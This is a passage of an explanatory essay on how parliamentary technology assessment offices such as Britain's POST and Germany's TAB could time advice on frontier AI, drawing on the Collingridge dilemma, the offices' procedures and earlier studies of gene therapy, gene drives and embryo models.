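# Can parliamentary technology assessment offices advise on frontier AI before its capabilities are clear?

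## What do parliamentary technology assessment offices do, and why is frontier AI a problem of timing?

Parliamentary technology assessment (TA) gives a legislature impartial analysis of a technology's possible effects and of the policy options. Members of parliament vote on gene editing, telemedicine and nuclear fusion with few specialists of their own, while the government they scrutinise has many in its ministries. TA offices exist to narrow that gap. The British Parliament set up its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989, and the German parliament set up the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials) in 1990. More than 20 such institutions now cooperate in a European network, EPTA, according to TAB's activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB, 2026).

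Each of these offices has to decide when to study a technology. If it starts early, there is little evidence to draw on, but if it waits, its findings may reach legislators after companies, hospitals or armies have come to depend on the technology. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, makes this choice harder than usual because new models arrive within months of each other and developers often learn what a model can do only after building it.

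### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its usual form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are known, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

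Collingridge's own example was the motor car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that in 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing a great deal else. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one the "control horn". Each situation lacks one of the two things needed to avoid a harm, which are knowledge that the technology has or will have the harmful effect and the power to change the technology.

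The effects of a young technology are hard to foresee because it is still changing shape, and they become visible only as people build it into products, use those products and scale them up, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. More study of AI at an early stage therefore helps only so far, because part of the evidence does not exist yet. People later lose the power to change a technology because of entrenchment, the growth of investment, habits and dependence around it. Croy describes this as growing interdependence: to change one mature technology, people have to change many others. For the car, these would include refineries, suburbs and jobs that depend on driving.

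How strict the dilemma is depends on the wording. Croy recasts it as a formal argument in which early control is impossible and late control is not feasible, which would make advising a legislature nearly pointless at any time. Collingridge wrote more loosely that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which allows for degrees of difficulty. He also proposed remedies, and critics have disputed both halves of the argument. At the outset, a TA office needs the dilemma's warning that a technology tends to be best understood and easiest to control at different times.

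### Frontier AI and the stages of a model's life

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question, so legislators cannot infer its likely effects from a list of intended uses. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if it has not changed. Statutes need a more stable criterion, and the European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its strictest class for such models if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Officials can check this number before a model is released, though it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

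Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Further rounds shape how the model responds to instructions. Nobody outside the developer can use the model yet, so there is no record of benefit or harm in use. A legislature can still examine how much computing power and electricity the training uses, where the data came from, how well the company guards the model against theft, and which tests it promises to run before release. It can use its usual powers to pass a law that compels disclosure or to question executives and ministers at a hearing.

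Deployment means putting a model to use, first inside the company that developed it and then with customers or the public. In internal deployment, the company's staff use the model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments, while customers may still have an older one. The model now has effects that can be observed, but they occur within one company, and outsiders learn of them only if the company discloses them or a law requires it to. In 2025, California's legislature passed a law requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

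Public deployment opens the model to everyone else, through an app, a connection that other firms build into their software, or a downloadable file of weights (the model's internal numbers). Evidence then accumulates fast as researchers run tests, users complain and courts hear cases. Existing law on consumer protection or medical devices also begins to apply. A legislature can examine all of this in the open. The developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

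The dilemma fits these stages roughly. Training is most like the car in 1908, and public deployment is most like the car today. But developers patch and replace individual models far more easily than a city moves its roads. AI becomes hard to reverse as data centres, long contracts, school and office routines, and software that relies on an AI service build up across many models. A legislature may therefore find AI as a whole hard to correct even if any one model is easy to fix, so a request for advice should make clear whether it concerns a particular model or the wider dependence on the technology.

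### POST: an office inside Parliament

POST is part of the British Parliament's administration and serves both Houses. Its head, Bennett, counts 13 permanent staff, eight of whom work on research (*The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, 2026). Each year, with help from about 30 doctoral students, they can produce roughly 30 major briefings on subjects from health to housing.

Members of either House, their staff and parliamentary teams can suggest topics to POST. POST adds these suggestions to a longlist with ideas from its staff and Board, and other research teams in Parliament comment on the list, partly to prevent duplication. POST then ranks the proposals by how much they would help parliamentarians do their work, how timely they are, how much POST's method would add, and whether the parliamentary libraries have already covered the topic. Bennett's account of timeliness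 includes the aim of having a good briefing ready "in advance of important developments".

The Board consists of MPs and peers, in proportion to party strength, and eminent researchers nominated by the national academies. It meets about once a quarter to discuss the proposals. Its formal power seems to have weakened. According to the British entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the Board determined all of POST's activities in 2012. Under POST's current *Editorial policy*, authors and the head of POST decide on topics and content, "sometimes in consultation" with the Board and colleagues.

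A doctoral student on a 13-week fellowship usually writes the POSTnote, POST's standard product, under the supervision of a permanent member of staff. POST first publishes a call for contributions, open for six to eight weeks. The fellow spends the first three weeks on the scope and the literature, interviews at most 15 people between weeks two and five, and must finish a draft by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues check it for impartiality and readability. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, including academics, the Board and the responsible government department or regulator, who have ten working days to respond. The head of POST and a professional editor do a final check in week 13.

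Under its writing guidance, POST may not offer conclusions or recommendations of its own. Its briefings can at most include a table of considerations for anyone weighing a policy. Making recommendations is left to POST's main clients, the select committees. These are cross-party groups of members that scrutinise government departments or broad policy areas and publish reports to which the government must respond. According to Bennett, committees use POST's briefings to choose subjects for inquiries, define terms and support their conclusions. Most of POST's influence on government therefore comes through documents that others write. From January to July 2025, 54 different debates, committee reports and library briefings cited its research.

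Legislators who need advice quickly can get it in other ways. The House of Commons Library handles most quick policy questions. POST answers confidential queries about its recent publications and puts members in touch with outside experts. It also helps to run a scheme that places academics in Parliament three days a week as "thematic research leads", with artificial intelligence among their subjects. Members can get an informed opinion sooner this way than from a briefing, but it won't have gone through the thirteen weeks of interviews and review that give a POSTnote its standing with all parties.

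### TAB: an outside operator and a cross-party group

Section 56a of the Bundestag's rules of procedure makes one committee responsible for commissioning technology assessments, and the committee may hand the scientific work to an institution outside the parliament's administration. The Bundestag (2025) gives three reasons for using an outside operator in its data handbook: it would be close to existing expertise, have more administrative freedom and run less risk of party influence. An institute of what is now the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) has been the operator since 1990, under contracts that the Bundestag puts out to tender every five years. The current contract runs to 2028 (KIT, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, 2023). Two partner organisations contribute, one of them mainly through horizon scanning, the regular search for developments that may later need a legislature's attention.

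Parliamentary groups (the parties' blocs in the Bundestag) and committees submit requests, so an individual member with an idea needs the support of one of them. TAB comments on each proposal's feasibility and on suitable aims and methods. The proposal then goes to the TA rapporteur group, which has one member from every parliamentary group, meets monthly and decides by consensus. The rapporteurs prepare all of the committee's decisions on TAB, from choosing topics to accepting finished reports. Consensus lets any party block a topic, but it also means that an approved study starts with every party's support, which matters a lot when the subject is contentious.

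The Bundestag suggests far more studies than TAB can carry out. In one selection round, TAB could take up 12 of close to 70 suggestions, according to the German entry in EPTA's 2012 *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. TAB's own researchers carry out each study, relying heavily on reports they commission from outside experts. TAB's director answers for the scientific accuracy of the result, and KIT may not instruct him on its content. TAB presents the report to the rapporteurs, who discuss it before accepting it. The Bundestag's committees then take it up, and the committee that uses a report is often not the one that ordered it. Between 2010 and 2016, the economic affairs committee took the lead on ten TAB reports and the research committee on eight.

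TAB has a little more freedom than POST to make recommendations. Its task includes working out where parliament may need to act and what it could do, and its full reports end with options for action from which the Bundestag can choose. These options can come close to recommendations. In its one-sentence summary of a short profile on rare earths, for example, TAB writes that Europe "must" develop its own mining, recycling and circular-economy strategies.

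TAB is a permanent body, but the parliamentary calendar still affects its work. After the early election of 2025, the Bundestag formed a new committee in May, but the rapporteur group, which prepares new commissions, resumed its monthly meetings only in September, after a gap of several months. TAB continued its existing studies during the gap, but parliament would have needed another way to put an unexpected AI development on the agenda.

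### The American model

Both offices trace their origins to the American Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress founded in 1972 and placed under a board with equal numbers of senators and representatives and of Democrats and Republicans. According to EPTA's entries on the two offices, OTA's creation prompted the German debate, which led to a decision only in 1989, and a visit to OTA by British parliamentarians did much to strengthen the campaign for POST. OTA's staff wrote long studies that set out policy options without choosing between them. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Since 2002, technology assessments have also been carried out by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. In 2019 GAO brought this work into a larger unit, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which publishes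 full assessments with policy options and two-page introductions to new technologies. Unlike POST and TAB, the unit belongs to an audit body, which otherwise mostly tells government agencies what to put right.

### Formats and how long they take

The offices' studies vary widely in scope and duration. A full assessment draws on commissioned expertise, sets out policy options and may take years. A rapid study answers a narrow question within weeks or a few months. TAB's version is the TA-Kompakt study, which TAB's *Working method* describes as a short project of smaller scope that the rapporteurs can order when the Bundestag needs information at short notice. POST publishes rapid responses, including two in May 2026 on climate tipping points and a digital targeting system for the British armed forces.

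| Format | Purpose | Length | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAB full assessment | Deep interdisciplinary analysis with options for action | No fixed length; the five reports TAB published in 2023 came to 1,000 pages | Committee and TAB agree it study by study; topics chosen by July 2024 fill the programme into 2026 |
| TA-Kompakt study | Condensed analysis of a selected, topical question | Shorter and less deep than a full assessment; no page limit in TAB's activity reports | Agreed study by study; examples run from two months to over a year |
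| TAB topic profile | First orientation on a trend that horizon scanning has picked up | About ten pages | None in TAB's activity reports |
| POSTnote | Concise review of the evidence in its policy context | At most 3,600 words, plus a summary of 300 to 600 | 13 weeks of production; three to six months for POST's briefings in general |
| POSTbrief | Briefing outside the POSTnote template, based on a smaller literature review | No separate figure from Bennett | No separate figure from Bennett |
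| POST rapid response | Short briefing on a topical question | Shorter than a POSTnote; no word limit from Bennett | None from Bennett |
| POST horizon scan | Issues that Parliament may face in the next five years | No figure from Bennett | None from Bennett; the 2024 scan consulted hundreds of experts |

The wide range for TA-Kompakt comes from two early cases. According to TAB's report for 2023, the committee gave it two months for a study of ChatGPT, and it delivered in time for a hearing that April. TAB began a study of nuclear fusion in December 2023 and planned to finish by March 2024, but the published version appeared in January 2025. A short format evidently allows a fast study but doesn't guarantee one, and the ChatGPT study also had a committee waiting for it and a scheduled hearing.

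The durations in the table also leave out the wait before work starts. A suggestion that reaches POST just after a Board meeting may wait about three months for the next one. If the call for contributions closes before the fellow arrives, the call and production together take around five months, so the member who asked the question gets an answer about eight months after asking. A study that depends on TAB's regular selection of topics can wait even longer. These delays are tolerable for forest management but awkward for frontier AI, because a model released in week eleven of work on a POSTnote comes out after the draft has gone to outside reviewers, and POST does not normally update a briefing after publication.

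Both offices have noticed the problem in general terms. TAB's priorities for 2024 and 2025 include shorter formats that let it respond more flexibly to parliament's needs. POST and the Commons Library are developing short evidence syntheses with outside experts as co-authors. According to *What we do*, POST already offers Rapid Evidence Assessments, which university researchers help produce from a search of academic databases. But these databases are slow to cover AI models, whose developers tend to publish test results on their own websites on the day of release.

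### Advising, regulating and testing

Regulating and testing frontier AI are jobs for bodies other than TA offices. A regulator applies the law to companies. The European Commission does this for general-purpose models under the AI Act, and it can demand documents and impose fines. A testing body runs experiments on the models. In Britain that is the AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release and with the developer's cooperation.

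POST and TAB do neither. They cannot compel a company to hand over a model or a document. They normally rely on reading, interviews and workshops, and TAB also commissions reports from outside experts. TAB could in principle pay a laboratory to run a test as one of those reports, within the budget the committee has agreed for the study. POST's fellows have 13 weeks and no such budget. The committees they serve can obtain information more easily, since a House of Commons select committee can send for witnesses and papers, and a good briefing can help its members decide what to ask for.

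The offices' evidence on frontier AI is therefore almost always second-hand, because a developer or an institute has tested the model and decided how much to disclose before a parliamentary adviser reads about it. This matters little for most technologies, which universities and public agencies study independently. But while a frontier model is being trained and deployed internally, the developer may hold nearly all the relevant evidence, and a POST fellow's only source may be an interview with its staff.

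## Does the dilemma leave a legislature any good moment to seek advice?

A strict reading of the Collingridge dilemma leaves a legislature no good moment to ask for advice on a frontier model, because by the time advisers can say much about the model's effects, those effects are very hard for parliament to change. Collingridge did not draw that conclusion. He thought most attempts to escape the dilemma had gone wrong by trying to predict better.

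### The steps of the argument

Applied to a legislature that wants advice, the dilemma rests on five assumptions:

1. Avoiding a harm takes both knowledge of it and the power to change the technology.
2. Early in a technology's life, people have the power but too little knowledge to justify using it.
3. Late in its life, they have the knowledge, but change has become costly and slow.
4. Every moment at which a legislature could act is either early or late in this sense.
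5. Advice helps a legislature only by telling it what the effects will be.

If all five hold, advice comes either too early to be reliable or too late to be of much use.

Croy's formal version makes explicit that every moment is either early or late. The assumption about the purpose of advice comes from neither Croy nor Collingridge. Without that assumption, though, the argument shows only that technology is hard to control, and a legislature might still gain something by seeking advice.

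### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, turned away from forecasting social effects. A forecaster normally lists the possible outcomes of a decision, gives each a probability and picks the option with the best average result. Collingridge thought that nobody facing a new technology can do this, because nobody can complete the list. The possibility of harm from leaded petrol had not occurred to people in 1908, so they could not have given it a probability. He called this "ignorance", to distinguish it from calculable risk.

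Collingridge based his method for deciding in ignorance on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can never prove a theory but can run tests that could show it to be false. Likewise, he argued, nobody can justify a choice about a new technology in advance, so a sensible decision-maker assumes that it may be wrong and prefers options whose errors will come to light quickly and be easy to correct. Genus and Stirling contrast this with the more usual view that a decision is rational only if officials can fully justify it, which gives officials a reason to play down what they don't know.

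Collingridge described the aim in several ways that he regarded as equivalent. To see how they differ, suppose a government agency wants to use an AI service to sort claims for disability benefits.

The decision is *corrigible* if the agency would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage would be small and quick to undo. Caseworkers could decide a random sample of claims again each week, and the agency could keep the records it needs to reopen old cases. Without the sample, the agency might learn of wrongful refusals only through appeals, many months later.

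*Controllability* concerns how well people can steer a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. A system is easy to control if its controllers can respond to an error quickly and lose little in the meantime. Collingridge called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost". The agency's control cost is low if it can change a setting so that the service only advises on claims instead of deciding them, and high if it must first renegotiate a ten-year contract. Where nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them.

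*Flexibility* means keeping future options open. The agency would retain enough trained caseworkers to take over, and perhaps a second supplier. The choice is *insensitive to error* if a mistake would be too brief and minor to make much difference to the final result. Using the service only for reminder letters at first would meet this test, because the agency would only have to apologize for a badly worded letter.

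Such precautions usually cost money. The agency would be paying caseworkers partly to repeat work a machine had already done, and Collingridge acknowledged that high flexibility is generally expensive.

Collingridge applied the word "corrigibility" to decisions, while AI safety researchers use it for an AI system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resistance. A decision to adopt a system that is corrigible in this second sense can still be hard to reverse. For example, a hospital might be unable to do without a model that accepts shutdown at once, because the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

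He also identified features that make decisions hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Frontier AI has the capital spending and the specialised infrastructure, even if single models are easy to replace. He also warned of a "hedging circle", in which electricity planners forecast rising demand and build large power stations to be on the safe side. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. Data centres could produce a similar circle if governments approved them because of forecast demand for AI and companies then looked for ways to fill them.

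This changes what a legislature would ask its advisers. During a model's training, an adviser cannot say how it will affect employment in law firms, but she can find out whether the developer intends to publish the weights, how long public bodies' contracts will run, who would notice a fault and how soon a supplier could withdraw the service. These questions concern the arrangements around the model, and she can answer many of them before anyone knows its full abilities. They are most useful before a ministry signs the contract or the developer publishes the weights.

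Croy agrees that correctable decisions are valuable but doubts that anyone can follow Collingridge's rule without some forecasting. A ministry has to decide how much monitoring and spare capacity to buy, and the right amount depends on how frequent and severe mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908, for example, nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor air pollution from cars, so nobody could have estimated the cost of doing so. Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy objects that this overlooks the purpose of technology, which is to achieve something. People have reason to pay for control only if they expect errors bad enough to justify the cost, and when a problem is pressing, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be better.

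The objection works well against a rule of always taking the most correctable option, but less well against inexpensive precautions. A legislature can see without a forecast that a contract with a yearly break clause is easier to undo than one without, and the clause may cost very little. It would need something close to a forecast before banning the publication of model weights, because researchers and small firms would lose something they value now. Early advice is therefore likely to be most dependable on modest measures, which is useful but leaves the most consequential choices unsettled.

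### Who is able to make the correction

Genus and Stirling consider the differences in power between the people who know about a technology and the people who can change it, whom the argument so far has treated as one group. They draw largely on parts of Collingridge's work that later writers on responsible innovation cite less than the dilemma. Competing firms or countries may all race to perfect one design without exploring alternatives. Organisations with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism, and the experts they commission tend to be optimistic and to focus on technical matters. Collingridge also described the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. A parliamentary office could face a similar problem if every well-informed witness on a new model worked for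 its developer.

Collingridge wanted public debate about technical decisions to continue for as long as a technology is in use. Genus and Stirling fault him for offering no way to decide who counts as affected or to give weaker groups any influence over the outcome. The standard of accountability they propose concerns present conduct, so applying it does not require foreseeing the results. They would ask developers and governments whether they include outsiders, work in the open, proceed in small steps and keep their choices reversible.

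The dilemma's claim that a young technology is easy to change may hold only for the technology's makers. A parliament cannot change a training run it has never heard of, even if the developer could revise its plans in an afternoon. A legislature can easily control a technology early on only if it has legal powers that reach the developer and some way of learning when to use them. An office can usefully advise early on whether the legislature has both. Without forecasting anything, it can establish who makes the decisions about a model, what they must disclose and which groups have no say.

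This criticism does little to solve the problem of not knowing a technology's effects in advance. Wider participation may bring out better guesses, but neither citizens nor experts can observe effects that have not yet occurred. Genus and Stirling concede that later approaches still struggle to give affected groups real influence. They also admit that a preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which call for rapid and far-reaching action.

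In Collingridge's later work, learning by trial and error depends on interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto". TAB's rapporteurs come close to this because they choose topics by consensus. A veto protects a minority from a rash decision, but a party that likes things as they are could also use it to block the study that would reveal a mistake.

### Learning while the technology takes shape

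The assumption that every moment is either early or late is probably the weakest of the five. Croy argues that many technologies, if not most, lie in between and that predictions about them improve gradually. An electric car was a new product in 1990, yet people could foresee its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. He would have developers pursue varied designs while knowledge is scarce, including some that are easy to correct, and narrow the choice as the evidence grows.

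Some effects of a technology also become known sooner than others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson reviews some forty years of regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit substances whose behaviour chemists already understand. The slow and bitter disputes arose mostly where the way of causing harm was new, as when chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. Parson also counts AI among the difficult cases, but because the name covers many activities with different risks. The dilemma may therefore be more severe for some effects of AI than for others.

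Two schools of technology assessment have tried to use the period in between. Constructive technology assessment developed in the Netherlands out of dissatisfaction with studies that took a finished design as given and advised governments on its impact. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes it as a way of modulating technological development while it is going on. One strategy is technology forcing, in which a regulator typically sets a requirement that existing products cannot meet. Another is strategic niche management, in which people try out a technology in a protected setting before it has to compete. A third is to look for settings where developers and other groups can align their plans.

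Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* describes a division of labour in which laboratories design products with little thought for social effects and regulators later set limits on their use. Constructive TA would change this by bringing users, affected citizens and regulators into the design work. In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, Schot (2001) argues that because technological development is unpredictable, developers should repeat the work of anticipation throughout design and again in use, when unforeseen effects appear. They should also organise development so that they can postpone or alter choices. He cites a waste disposal site whose design allowed later changes to reduce the risk, which gave designers and social groups time to negotiate what would count as safe.

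Schot also describes four intensive workshops on traffic congestion in 1995, in which residents of the Dutch city of Groningen produced several feasible schemes. The designers of the city's traffic system, whose participation was essential, were absent, so the residents and engineers had no chance to learn from each other. A parliamentary workshop on AI could easily have the same problem if no engineer from a developer attended.

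If people keep redesigning a technology while they use it, they will learn some of its effects while it is still fairly easy to change. Frontier AI suits this approach better than the motor car did, because developers can try each new version on a limited group of users first. But the approach depends on access, which POST and TAB cannot compel, and before release the developer decides whom to invite. Entrenchment also remains a problem, because a solution that suits the first users can keep shaping development long afterwards, an effect that Schot and others call path dependence.

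Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, would place the assessors inside the research programme. Their example was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, on which the American government was spending more than $400 million in the 2001 fiscal year. Officials promised sweeping benefits, while the entrepreneur Bill Joy warned of disaster from machines that copy themselves. Guston and Sarewitz thought people could do something useful before settling which forecast was right. People prepare for hurricanes with building codes and emergency plans, though they cannot predict a particular storm far ahead. With less familiar dangers, the best course is often to take a small, informed step, provided that someone watches the results closely.

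Real-time TA divides monitoring into four kinds of work done at the same time. Assessors study how society responded to comparable innovations in the past, and map which laboratories are working on what. They also follow public knowledge and attitudes through surveys and media analysis, and bring researchers and members of the public together to discuss possible effects. In one imagined case, chemists are developing tiny crystals that would float in the air and trap pollutants. Early surveys might show that people were afraid of inhaling the crystals, and the chemists could then change their research before a product reached the market. To test whether the process works, assessors would record the expected effects at the start and the alternatives raised in the discussions, and later compare both with the choices the laboratories had made.

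Guston and Sarewitz also criticise parliamentary TA offices for regularly waiting for a political trigger before they begin and for working at a distance from laboratories. These offices therefore risk being either politically irrelevant or technically inadequate. Guston and Sarewitz propose spreading assessment across many institutions, though they do not deny that Congress needs its own scientific adviser. A legislature would then rely on continuous observation instead of looking for one good moment to seek advice. A 13-week fellowship at POST cannot provide continuous observation, but a POST fellow could draw on other people who do.

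The two authors acknowledge several of the remaining difficulties. Even in 2002 nanotechnology was too large and varied for a single assessment, and the public may see little point in discussing a product that does not exist. Other critics object that studying imagined harms draws attention away from present ones. Watching a technology develop can shorten the time between an effect and its discovery, but it does not give anyone the power to intervene. Parliament still has to act before companies and public bodies become too dependent on the technology.

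### What an early assessment can be worth

An invented example shows how timing affects the value of an assessment. A legislature is considering a new AI service that might cause a serious problem. Regulating now costs £20 million and prevents the problem. Waiting costs nothing unless the problem appears, and then correcting it costs £80 million. The legislature can also spend £4 million to commission an assessment and require companies to report faults. If the problem then appears, the legislature learns of it sooner and has options ready, so correcting it costs only £40 million.

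Let *p* be the probability of the problem. The expected cost of each choice, meaning its average cost over many such cases, is the amount the legislature pays whether or not the problem occurs, plus *p* times the cost of correction.

| Choice | Expected cost | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 80*p* | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Assessment with reporting duty | 4 + 40*p* | 6 | 16 | 28 |
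| The same assessment, delivered late | 4 + 70*p* | 7.5 | 25 | 46 |

At a probability of 0.3, the timely assessment is the best choice, with an expected cost of 16. Its expected cost is 4 + 40*p*, which is lower than the 80*p* for waiting when the probability is above 0.1, and lower than the 20 for regulation when the probability is below 0.4. Below 0.1, preparing for the problem costs more than it saves, and above 0.4, the legislature does better to prevent the problem outright.

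The assessment in this example predicts nothing, as the problem is equally likely with or without it. All of its value comes from making a mistake easier to correct, as Collingridge recommended. But the example also supports Croy, because the legislature must have some reason to think that the problem's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which is itself a very rough forecast.

Now suppose the assessment arrives after companies and agencies have come to depend on the service, and correction costs 70. At a probability of 0.3, the assessment's expected cost is 4 + 21, or 25, the highest of the three choices. The legislature has spent 4 to save an expected 3. With correction at 70, the assessment is not the best choice at any probability. As the cost of correction rises from 40, the range of probabilities in which the assessment is best narrows, and it vanishes at 64, where all three choices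 cost 20 at a probability of 0.25. Whether a study is worth commissioning can therefore depend on how far the office's evidence lags behind the newest models.

The figures hold only if money can correct any problem, which is untrue of some of the harms people fear most from AI. Suppose there is a small chance of permanent harm, costing 1,000, that only early regulation would prevent. A chance of 1 in 250 adds 4 to the expected cost of the assessment, making it equal to that of regulation, and any higher chance makes regulation the better choice. Parson's account of past regulation is generally favourable, but he similarly cautions that letting controls catch up with a technology works only if nature does not suffer sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime. Where the stakes are high, he favours earlier and broader controls, provided the authorities can tighten or loosen them as they learn.

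Other omissions from the example count against regulating early. Rules may deprive people of benefits. If those benefits were worth 15, regulation would cost 35, and the assessment would remain the best choice up to a probability of nearly 0.8. The example also assumes that the legislature knows which rule to pass, which the dilemma gives good reason to doubt. If an early rule had only an even chance of preventing the problem, the expected cost of regulating would be 32, more than that of waiting.

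The assessment may also fail. If parliament ignores it, the public pays 4 for the study and possibly the full 80 later. Genus and Stirling would ask who pays these sums, since the cost of a late correction may fall on people who lost their benefits while the savings from light regulation go to the supplier. No one can assign a probability to a harm they haven't thought of. The reporting duty may be worth more than the study against such a harm, because a caseworker can report a fault that no adviser thought to look for.

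## What does the offices' work on earlier technologies show about timing?

Whether an assessment is late depends on when the relevant decisions are made. A study can miss a vote even when the technology barely exists, and a study that takes six years can still be finished before anyone has had to decide anything. Judging the offices' timing therefore requires the dates of both the studies and the decisions around them.

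Both sets exist for the six studies below, which come from three offices and span four decades. The studies are not a random sample, because those with good records tend to be the ones that attracted attention.

| Study | State of the technology | Delivered | Nearby decision or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, human gene therapy | No approved trial in patients | December 1984 | First approved treatment, September 1990 |
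| TAB, prenatal diagnosis | Blood tests already on sale | 3 April 2019 | Bundestag debate, 11 April 2019 |
| POST, embryo models | Laboratory research | 29 February 2024 | No formal government assessment of regulation by July 2025 |
| TAB, gene drives | Laboratory research | 4 December 2024 | Approval of field trials, still to come in 2024 |
| TAB, nuclear fusion | Experimental reactors, no power plant | 4 December 2024 (plan: March 2024) | Hearing on the legal framework, 3 July 2024 |
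| POST, solar radiation modification | Research, with outdoor experiments in prospect | July 2026 | Public research funding, April 2025 |

### Technologies still in the laboratory

The American OTA published *Human Gene Therapy* in December 1984, before any regulator had approved a trial of gene therapy, which treats a disease by changing a patient's genes. It was a background paper, shorter than the OTA's full assessments. The Californian researcher Martin Cline had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's permission, and Al Gore, then a member of the House of Representatives, had held hearings on the subject in 1982.

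OTA separated treatments by the cells they would alter. Changes to ordinary body cells end with the patient, and OTA thought they raised much the same questions as other experimental treatments. Changes to reproductive cells would pass to the patient's descendants, which made them far harder to justify. OTA could say this without forecasting which diseases would respond to treatment, or when.

Congress set up a bioethics board in 1985 and asked it to study human genetic engineering, among other things. Its members quarreled over abortion, and its advisory committee lapsed before reporting on the subject. In practice, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health oversaw the field by reviewing proposed trials one at a time. Doctors gave the first approved treatment in September 1990, almost six years after OTA's paper. OTA's distinction between altering inheritable genes and treating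 body cells has held up well. Since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering trials that would alter an embryo's inheritable genes, while gene therapies for body cells are on the market. OTA can't take much credit for this, because a presidential commission had drawn the same line in 1982.

TAB's study of gene drives took about as long to write as the time between OTA's paper on gene therapy and the first approved treatment of a patient. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population within a few generations. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. According to TAB (2020), the responsible committee chose the topic at the beginning of 2019 as one of 12 from nearly 50 proposals, and work was to start in 2020. TAB's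 call for expert reports, *Mögliche Anwendungen von Gene Drives im Vergleich mit alternativen Herangehensweisen*, set a deadline of 15 November 2020. At that time, nobody had a usable gene drive for rodents, and tests on insect pests had taken place only in the laboratory.

The rest of the work went slowly. *Gene Drives* (König, Kolleck and Sauter 2024) reports that the project leader and two colleagues had an incomplete draft by the summer of 2023. The leader then left TAB, and a colleague took over, thoroughly reworked the text and added literature up to May 2024. The committee accepted the report on 4 December 2024, nearly six years after choosing the topic.

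In most fields that would be far too late, but gene drives were still in the laboratory. Researchers had suppressed or altered caged populations of malaria mosquitoes and had built the first, less effective systems for mice. They had no field data, and TAB concluded that nobody could reliably judge the benefits or the environmental risks without it. *Gene drives*, TAB's English summary, identifies the next decision as the conditions under which a country would approve a first field trial. It offers the Bundestag options such as funding research on gene drives that stay within a limited area, supporting an international register of projects, and bringing opposing groups together to agree on what a risk assessment should examine.

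The long schedule had one advantage. TAB had planned to compare gene drives with other ways of controlling malaria, farm pests and invasive rodents. König and colleagues write that the importance of the conditions for field trials became clear only during the project, and TAB then commissioned an extra study of the public and scientific debate. A report finished in early 2021 might have missed the importance of these conditions. But members of the Bundestag did not wait for TAB's report before asking about gene drives. The government was already answering their written questions in August 2021 (Bundestag 2021), and TAB held a public discussion on malaria vaccines and gene drives in April 2022.

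No German bill depended on the report, and most of its options concern research funding or international rules. Events elsewhere have since supported its emphasis on politics. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium. Target Malaria had released genetically modified mosquitoes there, although these did not yet carry a gene drive.

POST was much quicker with human stem cell-based embryo models. Researchers grow these structures from stem cells, without fertilising an egg, and use them to study early development. In 2023 several laboratories announced unusually complete models. British law on embryo research dates from 1990, when nobody had such structures in mind. On 29 February 2024 POST published a POSTnote on the science, the difficulties and opportunities of regulating it, and outside groups' efforts to fill the gaps in the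 law.

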